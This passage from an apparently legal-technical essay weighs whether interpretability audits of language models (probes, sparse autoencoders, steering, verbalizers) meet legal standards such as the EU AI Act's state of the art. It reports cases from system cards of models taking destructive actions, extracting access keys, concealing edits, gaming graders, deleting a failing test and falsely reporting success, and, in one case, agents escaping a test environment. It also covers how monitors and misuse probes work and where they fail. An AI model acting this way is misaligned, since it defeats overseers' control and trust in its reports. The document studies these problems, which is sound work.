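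For Mythos Preview, the researchers studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting a colleague's work, which they had already seen in internal use. They cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of the model continue them, with and without steering. Some of the steering directions were *emotion vectors*, which the researchers derived from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Others represented character traits such as caution.

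Steering the model towards calm and relaxation made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering it towards perfectionism or caution. Anthropic had not quite expected the result for emotions. It then found the same pattern in unsteered transcripts, where positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. Because the steering experiments and the unsteered transcripts agree, this is the best-supported explanation of a behaviour in the series. The finding applies to an earlier version of the model in which the problem was worse, and Anthropic offers only a tentative explanation for the effect of emotions.

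Another experiment in the same investigation should make auditors careful about warning signs. A user had asked the model to submit a signed software change, but the model lacked the necessary access keys and tried to extract them from the memory of the program that supervised it. During this search, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature reduced the search, and so did weakening it. Weakening it led the model to attempt the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it led the model to declare the task unsafe and refuse.

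In other settings, moderately strengthening these features increased the unwanted action, and strengthening them further suppressed it. Anthropic believes that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness. At low levels they may make the action more salient, and at high levels they may trigger a refusal. A high reading can therefore precede the forbidden action or help prevent it, and an auditor can't tell which without an experiment.

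The researchers had less success tracing how later training had changed these behaviours. They compared the final model with the version that had completed only the first stage of training. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased most, while concealment and destructive actions had declined somewhat. They struggled to attribute the changes to particular internal representations, partly because the effect of a feature often changed during training. In some cases, however, they found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases, a simple method that had also worked in the reward-model game.

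### Screening transcripts during training

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used SAE features to screen training transcripts on a large scale, which neither AuditBench nor CHIVE had tested. An automated procedure first identified features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers then sampled transcripts at intervals, recorded each feature's highest activation and flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top one per cent of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which a feature had activated for an innocent reason, such as the model writing fiction about a liar. People then read the most worrying groups.

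If the transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about one in a hundred of them whether or not anything is wrong. The method's value therefore depends on how the flagged transcripts are then sorted. In its account of the screening, Anthropic does not state how many transcripts the system flagged, how many a person confirmed, or how many of those its other monitors would have caught. Without these numbers, nobody can calculate how much the SAE added.

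Three published examples show what the screening can find. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model bypassed the limits of its tools by running system commands from an application menu. In the third, the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool to do it, because of a mistake in the training scenario. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this.

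The result was a valid solution, so a check of the result alone would probably have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for getting round a restriction, while its activations represented this as wrong, could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company reports no test of whether the guilt feature influenced the model's choice. That matters less here, because the screening only had to direct a person to a faulty scenario, and the person could then confirm the fault by reading it. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that it found this way. It never used the features directly as a training signal, which could have taught the model to avoid activating them without changing its conduct.

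An earlier version of this monitoring, described in the Opus 4.6 card, was less useful. One class of features for evaluation awareness activated for genuine reasons in about one of every 1,000 training transcripts. In these transcripts, the model had typically said that it suspected a test, so a text search could have found the remark.

### Cover-ups and imagined graders

The most dramatic readings in the series have the weakest causal support. Two transcripts from internal Claude Code sessions show early versions of Mythos Preview hiding what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up,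 and the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the other transcript, the user had told the model not to read certain records because they contained the answer to its task. The model's search was too broad and displayed the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features had been active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that the leak was an accident.

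White-box evidence adds more for the model with the configuration file than for the one with the leaked answer. The model with the leaked answer explained in its visible reasoning how it would avoid suspicion, so an attentive reader needed no other evidence of concealment. The model with the configuration file had offered an innocent reason, and the internal readings count against that reason. A court might find such evidence about purpose especially valuable, but Anthropic reports no steering test for either transcript. Given the experiment with the unsafe-code feature, one can't assume that an active concealment feature caused the concealment. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final model.

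In a third transcript, a safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model agreed that this was right. It then planned to leave an opening where the user could add the setting later. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's text described the workaround as legitimate. To reconcile these findings, Anthropic suggests that the model registered that it was circumventing a check but did not regard this as wrong. That may be so, but an auditor using only the SAE would probably have written a harsher report.

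In two training transcripts, the verbalizer's text referred to a grader that the model never mentioned. In one, the user had forbidden macros. The model used them anyway and added a variable to its script indicating that it had not, apparently to fool an automatic check. In the other, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's text referred to grading at about 10 per cent of the positions in this transcript.

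In the second case, the SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic still trusts the verbalizer because the references were so frequent, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but if agreement between two tools is treated as confirmation and disagreement only as a defect in one of them, the comparison can hardly ever count against the finding. The prompt had also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, which is an obvious source for the references. Anthropic says it did not test whether the awareness affected the model's output.

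Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an AI agent was by then doing most of this reading. Anthropic gave the agent an NLA for each transcript and told it to look for places where the internal representations conflicted with the model's stated reasoning or went beyond it. The transcripts were ones that Anthropic's behavioural monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result.

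In the six most common themes, the model represented a task as having a grader, an action it was taking as destructive, a user or scenario as an attempt at manipulation, facts it was stating as invented, notes to its own later sessions as self-preservation, and a user as having given consent when they had not. In an example of the last theme, a policy rule stopped the model from deleting rows from a live database. The model considered handing the task back to the user, then applied a workaround without asking. Just before it did so, the NLA text suggested that the user had already approved.

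In the grader example, the model was auditing expenses. One receipt broke several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and note the overlap. Its final report gave the double-counted total without the note, and the NLA text from when it made that decision included "maybe the grader is lenient". A reader could have noticed the missing note by comparing the reasoning with the report. The NLA text adds a possible motive, which would be useful if it were reliable.

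That part of the card does not establish that the method is reliable. Anthropic does not say how often the six themes appeared or give results from ordinary transcripts, so a reader cannot tell whether a hundred transcripts with imagined graders would be many or few. It also reports no steering. Because the agent was told to find discrepancies in conversations that already looked suspicious, one would expect it to find some. Anthropic is careful about individual readings, though. For instance, it does not treat the notes about self-preservation as worrying, since the NLA text described self-preservation from the outside and did not express a wish to survive.

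### Release decisions and the place of the findings

A white-box finding can inform a release decision as a reason to hold a model back or to trust the other tests. Anthropic relies on automated tests of dangerous capabilities, which determined the level of safeguards, to explain its release of Sonnet 4.5, and does not cite the findings about evaluation awareness. Interpretability has a clearer role in the Opus 4.6 card, where Anthropic cites it along with improved tests and evidence from pilot use to argue that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems. Anthropic also used steering to look for sandbagging on biology questions, and found that suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal made no significant difference to the scores.

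Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because capability tests had shown that it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The white-box work had its most direct effect before that decision, when it led to corrections in training. The executive summary for Opus 5 bases its rating of very low alignment risk on a comparison with an earlier model and the absence of new worrying properties, and doesn't mention the NLA findings.

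The place of the work in the cards has changed as well:

| Model and date | White-box tools | Material | Place in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | SAE, steering | Alignment tests, automated audits | Separate section of about 26 pages |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | SAE, attribution graphs, verbalizer, steering | Training transcripts, case studies, alignment tests | Spread over case studies and two sections |
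| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | SAE, verbalizer, steering | Training transcripts, internal coding sessions, automated audits | Separate section of about 32 pages |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | NLA with an AI investigator | Transcripts flagged by behavioural monitors | About four pages under "Reliability of this assessment" |

In the first of these cards, Anthropic described its investigation as an initial effort and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release testing. Five months later, it wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. In the April card, it opened the white-box section with a list of recurring methods but noted that it had never before monitored features on such a scale. By July, Anthropic was using the work to check the rest of the assessment, reasoning that a clever enough model could fool tests of its behaviour. It also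 said it had already used the procedure for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Running the same procedure on successive models is closer to an established practice than designing a new investigation each time. The July card is therefore stronger evidence of an established practice than the earlier cards, although one developer's habits cannot show what most developers accept. It is weaker evidence that the procedure works, because its short section has no controls, steering or measured rates, while the long sections in the September and April cards include controls, steering and some measured rates. Anthropic may have done such checks and left them out, but an expert who wants to prove practical suitability can cite only what the company published.

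The July card has two gaps that matter more than its length. The first concerns sandbagging. In what Anthropic calls a lightweight black-box audit, a grader read 850 transcripts of capability tests and found nothing that would have affected the results. But reading transcripts was one of the methods that misled the blue team in the sandbagging game. The second gap concerns evaluation awareness. In the automated audits, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic does not know why. Opus 5 may recognise tests less often, or it may only mention them less. Anthropic refers readers to the white-box section for considerations that the model leaves unspoken, but that section has no figure comparable to the 7.6 per cent measured for Mythos Preview.

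## Routine use, outside checks and expert judgement

Anthropic's repeated use of one white-box procedure is one sign of maturity. A court or agency can also ask whether companies rely on a method every day, whether outsiders have repeated the work, and whether experts consider the method ready. The evidence of daily use is strongest for probes, which now screen customers' requests in commercial products.

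### Probes in running products

The most detailed account is Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). It describes probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since added probes informed by these findings to the public versions of Gemini.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. A prompt can run to about a million tokens, and the harmful request may take up only fifty of them. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If those fifty tokens score 10 each and 899,950 others score 0, the average is about 0.0006, which is too low to reveal the attack. In the tests, this probe missed 13.7 per cent of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1 per cent of those in very long ones.

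Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores. The version they chose takes a weighted average of the scores in every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which in this example is 10. Taking a maximum can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because a longer prompt has more places where a harmless phrase scores high by chance. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

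The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Test material | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | false alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | false alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
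| Attacks inside very long prompts | missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted total | | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The total error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to disturb almost no legitimate users. A probe can therefore miss two fifths of the attacks in one category and still have a total error below 3 per cent. An expert who quotes only the total would mislead a court. Kramár and colleagues also claim in one caption that their probes do better than language models, but Flash does slightly better in their own results, and the margins of error are too wide to show which is better.

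The difference in cost is much clearer. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway, while Flash has to process the whole prompt again. Google can also combine the two in a *cascade*, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8 per cent of cases passed on, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although here too the margins of error overlap.

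All these rates come from test sets, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one from live operation. The system it describes looks for requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange with the model and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. During one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at roughly 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the previous system, which used only separate classifiers.

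*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) illustrates how much less computation a probe needs than a separate model. A probe that reads all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

In an earlier post on classifiers that need little compute, Anthropic warned against taking its test results at face value before attackers had tried to adapt to the defence. The later system did face such attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. These figures describe the whole system, so the probe's error rate remains unknown. The system can tolerate quite a few false alarms from the first probe because a flagged exchange only goes on to a closer check.

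OpenAI uses probes for a different purpose: they are the first layer of the system that monitors its own models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of the programming agent Codex. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript.

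OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after the incident and knew what had happened. A live case in September is better evidence, because the system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the open internet. Neither result shows whether the probes or one of the later layers detected the problem.

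### Known requests and unknown tendencies

Finding a tendency to hide failures differs in several ways from finding fifty harmful tokens in a million. The customer's expert in the backup case, who would like to argue that a developer able to find the tokens could also have found the tendency, overlooks these differences.

A team that builds a misuse probe knows what it is looking for. Google's security experts wrote and labelled attacks, along with harmless questions that resemble them, so the researchers could count the probe's errors. Researchers can't do the same for a tendency that nobody has noticed, because they can't label examples of it.

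The probe also detects a simpler property than a tendency to deceive. It identifies what the user is asking for, which the model must represent anyway to answer. A tendency to deceive concerns what the model would do in some future situation, and the model's activations on the current text may not encode that.

Errors in misuse detection are also easy to correct. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the probe has the error rates measured on short prompts. Out of a million requests, it flags about 91 of the 100 attacks and about 7,000 harmless requests, so roughly one flag in 78 is correct. The system is still useful because a second classifier can sort the flagged requests automatically. An auditor who suspects a concealed aim has to sort her leads by reading transcripts, steering the model or varying prompts, and she may never learn whether she was right.

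OpenAI's monitoring lies between the two tasks, since it looks for misconduct by the model, but presumably of kinds the company has already seen. This could help the customer, because false reports of success were a documented failure by April 2026, as in Anthropic's case of the deleted test file. The company in the backup case could have collected such transcripts and trained a probe on them. The probe might not have worked, given how badly the simplest Gemini probe performed when only the length changed. But the expert can draw on existing practice if she presents the defect as a known kind of failure. The record of misuse probes proves very little about a tendency that no one had described.

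### Outside access to frontier models

Outsiders have repeated some of Anthropic's findings about behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like Anthropic, they found that it recognised test situations better than earlier models did, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports. But Anthropic itself searched the model's features and ran the steering experiments, so the outside tests don't confirm those results. The institute's researchers have white-box experience from the sandbagging game, but they trained their probes on models prepared for the game. A government institute might also have examined a frontier model's internals confidentially, but that would count for little in court until someone published the results.

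In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much wider access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also proposed letting them examine a model's alignment, meaning how far it follows its developers' intentions, during training. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

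Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question those redactions.

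Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain unavailable to METR. It could train a probe using only activations and labelled examples, but to build an attribution graph it would need to know which components the network has and how they connect. It may be able to get some of this information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval if the question justifies it. METR's staff therefore seem able to do at least some white-box work, but it would repeat Anthropic's audits only if they chose to do that and published their findings.

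OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints (snapshots from training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Only Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has the announced task of analysing a model's internals. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that Goodfire's researchers will see internal signals from training runs and look for known risks and anomalies that conventional monitoring may miss. This is probably the closest thing to an outside examination of the internals of OpenAI's models. But Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some results published later, and the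 blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. A judge would have reason to treat Goodfire as a specialist supplier rather than an independent auditor.

The work of the other three may involve the internals only indirectly. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may sample from relevant checkpoints, which could mean only collecting their answers. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo's assignment could be the most useful for judging probes. Its team of six has access to the monitoring systems and will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect a model that covertly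 worked against its developers. If Apollo tests the probes separately from the other layers, its report could supply the error rate that is missing from OpenAI's account.

In the first phase, these assessors do not have the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may speak with. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and that it expects to deepen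 the relationships over time.

OpenAI also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Anthropic agrees that the rules on access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The right to publish was in dispute until recently. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of access.

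All these negotiations are about who may see and publish what. A protocol for a white-box audit would also have to settle technical questions, such as which layers to read, which ordinary transcripts to use as controls, how many false alarms to accept, and whether the auditors must first find a planted behaviour in a blind trial. Agreement on these points would matter in court because German judges accept a technical standard as evidence of what a profession regards as sound practice. Without such agreement, two teams could audit the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both defend their procedure as reasonable.

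### What experts say the methods can guarantee

Many of the experts' public statements concern AI safety in general, so they should be used carefully as evidence about interpretability. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Few documents in the field come closer to an official consensus. Its overall conclusion, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, is that risks are increasing, especially because existing safety practices cannot keep up with the models. This conclusion is too broad to be used to rank individual techniques.

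NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators say the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that models behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, thinks it is very difficult to draw conclusions from a test about anything beyond the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, says that evaluating systems of several agents instead of one model adds more sources of variation.

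Their comments were mostly about tests that pose questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. A customer could cite these comments, or the sandbagging game, to show that black-box testing leaves a gap, but not to show that a probe or an SAE would close it.

Interpretability researchers make limited claims even for their most mature application. Kramár and colleagues, the team behind Google's probes, write that they are "a long way from adversarial robustness" in detecting cyberattack requests. The team includes Neel Nanda, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. An expert witness could hardly offer a guarantee for an unknown tendency when these researchers offer none for a known category with thousands of possible test cases.

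Another limit is the amount of material that auditors have to interpret. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Anthropic's newest audit procedure also uses an AI agent to read the internal evidence. White-box tools add more material to interpret, so better access could make this problem worse before it makes audits more reliable.

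Amodei was more hopeful in 2025. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also warned that the field "must move fast if we want interpretability to mature in time to matter", which Scale AI's *Diagnosing AI* quotes to support combining interpretability with behavioural tests. In a dispute, a claimant could present the target as evidence that a leading developer considered such audits important, while the developer could answer that a goal for 2027 implies that reliable detection did not exist in 2025.

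Developers have made progress since then. They use probes in products, Anthropic has reported white-box findings on several released models, and OpenAI has brought in outside interpretability specialists. None of this amounts to reliable detection of most problems. Nobody can measure how reliable an audit of a released model is, because not all of the model's problems are known. In AuditBench, agents missed many planted behaviours even with the best tool. More capable agents may do better, and 2027 has not begun. But as of the end of November 2026, no published result comes close to establishing that developers have reached the target.

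In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still counts the ability to look inside a model among the things that determine whether people lose control of it, along with careful training and the developer's willingness to hold a model back. His outline for legislation includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, a mixture that would make sense even if interpretability were not ready on time.

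### Placing the techniques on the legal scale

Misuse probes are the strongest candidates for state of the art. They satisfy both the Kalkar wording and the stricter German ordinances because they have worked in live products. Whether they are also an accepted rule depends on who counts as a practitioner. Google and Anthropic use them against misuse, while OpenAI uses its probes for another purpose. One or two more adopters would probably be enough if the profession consists of the few leading developers, but there is too little evidence if it includes every company that offers a large language model.

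The other techniques are harder to classify because how widely a technique is used does not always match how well the science supports it. Anthropic has used NLAs repeatedly, for example, although experiments have raised doubts about whether the descriptions they produce are true.

In the table, "doubtful" means a well-informed court could decide either way. To count as part of the state of science, a technique needs both sound support and some reason to think the check is necessary.

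| Technique and purpose | State of science | State of the art | Accepted rules of technology | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse probe, for a known kind of harmful request | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Measured error rates and live operation at Google and Anthropic; no proof of use by most developers |
| Evaluation-awareness probe, for unspoken recognition of a test | Yes | Doubtful | No | Steering effects in three Anthropic models; weak agreement between tools; outsiders confirmed only the behaviour |
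| SAE search, for unknown tendencies | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Some useful finds in training transcripts; simpler methods usually do as well in comparisons |
| Attribution graph, to explain one observed answer | Yes, if an intervention confirms it | No | No | Successful interventions in research; case studies at one developer, partly without causal tests |
| Activation oracle or NLA, to describe hidden states in words | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Oracles help on some planted behaviours; NLAs are in repeated use at Anthropic; many false details and no gain on natural behaviours |

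## What duties set at the state of the art ask of developers

Under a duty set at the state of the art, the customer in the backup case would have to show more than a promising publication, but not that most developers use the method. The EU's AI Act expressly sets such a duty for the most capable models. American law mostly requires companies to take reasonable care, which leads to similar arguments about what works and what it costs.

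### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Since August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

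Article 55's requirement for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art is awkward for new methods. A protocol becomes standardised once people have agreed on it, and the state of the art is normally ahead of that agreement. Nobody has yet standardised a protocol for white-box audits, so a developer could argue that Article 55 cannot require such audits. A regulator could reply that the reference to the state of the art would mean little if developers could always wait for a standards body.

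The AI Act does not define the state of the art, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, drafted its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that gives providers one way to demonstrate compliance. Following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal obligations.

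The Code's glossary uses its own scale. *Best practice* is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. The *state of the art* is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The Code also recognises "more innovative" measures that go beyond the state of the art.

Best practice closely resembles the accepted rules of technology in the Kalkar decision. Its definition also settles who counts as a practitioner, since only acceptance by providers matters, not acceptance by academics or outside auditors. The Code's state of the art is harder to match to one of the Kalkar levels. Its definition refers to the forefront of research, which sounds like the state of science, and it doesn't require a method to have succeeded in practice, whereas the German ordinances on the state of the art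 largely do. But a definition at the top level would leave no room above it for more innovative measures.

The requirements for evaluations also suggest that the definition falls below the top level. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, indicate behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. A technique that researchers described last month will seldom produce results that meet all three requirements. The definition is therefore closer to the middle level, although it extends further into research than the German ordinances do.

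A recital to the Code states that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 3.2 is stricter for model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. A provider may have to update its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, if evaluation methods improve materially after a release. Providers may also use a different method if they can demonstrate equal or better safety.

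### Model internals in the Code

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. The following passages come closest, because they concern the model's internals, its written reasoning or the access that evaluators receive.

| Passage | Content | Consequence for a white-box audit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Examples of evaluation methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and model organisms | No white-box method among the examples |
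| Measure 3.5 | After release, outside evaluators receive the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | No right to activations |
| Measure 5.1 | Examples of safeguards, including emerging ones that make written reasoning more transparent | Optional |
| Measures 7.1 and 10.1 | Providers describe the model's architecture to the AI Office | Information for the regulator, not for auditors |
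| Measure 7.3 | Providers report what access their own and outside evaluators had | The AI Office can see whether anyone had white-box access |
| Measure 7.5 | Providers report developments such as written reasoning becoming harder to read | Could be a reason to look at activations |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Accuracy may be shown by techniques that increase transparency, such as readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" | Optional |
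| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability or transparency is a possible source of systemic risk | Providers have to consider it when they identify risks |
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluation teams receive adequate access, including activations and gradients "as appropriate" | The clearest basis for white-box work |
| Appendix 3.5 | Qualified outside evaluators receive the same kind of access for evaluations | Extends that basis to outsiders, with exceptions |

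Appendix 3.4 requires providers to grant access to activations "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a provider has to grant this access if the planned evaluation needs it. A provider that plans only to ask questions and grade the answers could argue that its evaluators don't need activations.

Appendix 3.2 makes that answer harder to defend. It requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The glossary's definition of deception explicitly covers a model detecting a test and underperforming. If a model often recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, its developer has to address the problem, and steering is one way to do so. But the Code mentions fine-tuning and prompt engineering as ways to draw out a model's abilities, and further training helped most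 in the sandbagging game. A developer could therefore comply without interpretability tools.

Outside evaluators' right to activations also has two exceptions. A provider may do without outside evaluators if it considers the model similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in practice because few people outside the large developers have experience with white-box audits of frontier models.

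In the backup case, one customer's lost records are not a systemic risk. But a tendency to conceal failures might be relevant to loss of control, which the Code lists as a systemic risk that may emerge from deception. The company may therefore have had to look for this tendency, though neither Article 55 nor the Code required it to use an SAE. EU product liability law is separate and can apply a stricter standard.

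### American state statutes

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for large frontier developers that relies mainly on disclosure. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of California's SB 53, requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches, among other things, "industry-consensus best practices" and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The section does not mention the state of the art or a method of audit. Industry-consensus practices would belong to the lowest Kalkar level, and the developer only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them.

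The statute does require the developer to comply with its own framework. A company that promises a white-box audit before every release would therefore violate the law by skipping one, while a competitor that made no such promise would not. This could make careful companies reluctant to promise such audits. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* says that developers must disclose how they "handle" outside standards. That requirement does not by itself set a technical level.

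Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that Illinois added an audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the audit covers the company's compliance with the statute and its internal controls, so the auditor could find that the company followed its framework perfectly without examining any of a model's activations.

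The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Those would include records of a white-box audit if the developer's framework called for one. The provision would be difficult to read as giving the auditor a right to conduct a new audit of the model's internals.

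California has since gone further with SB 813. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. In that version, a new commission writes *minimum compliance standards*, which cover what state law requires, and *advanced safety standards*, which cover systems that substantially exceed those requirements and incorporate "emerging best practices". The commission must review both at least once a year.

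An advanced safety standard would probably be close to the middle Kalkar level, and it could one day describe a white-box audit. The bill leaves the choice of methods to the commission and rules out liability based solely on a failure to meet one of these standards. A claimant could still try to use a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer does.

### Reasonable care and industry custom

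Complying with a safety statute usually does not protect an American company from a negligence claim, because courts treat compliance as evidence of care, not proof of it. The customer has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the loss. A business customer may first have to show that its loss is not purely financial, because many courts leave such losses to the contract between the parties. The two sides could argue over whether lost records are damaged property or only a financial loss.

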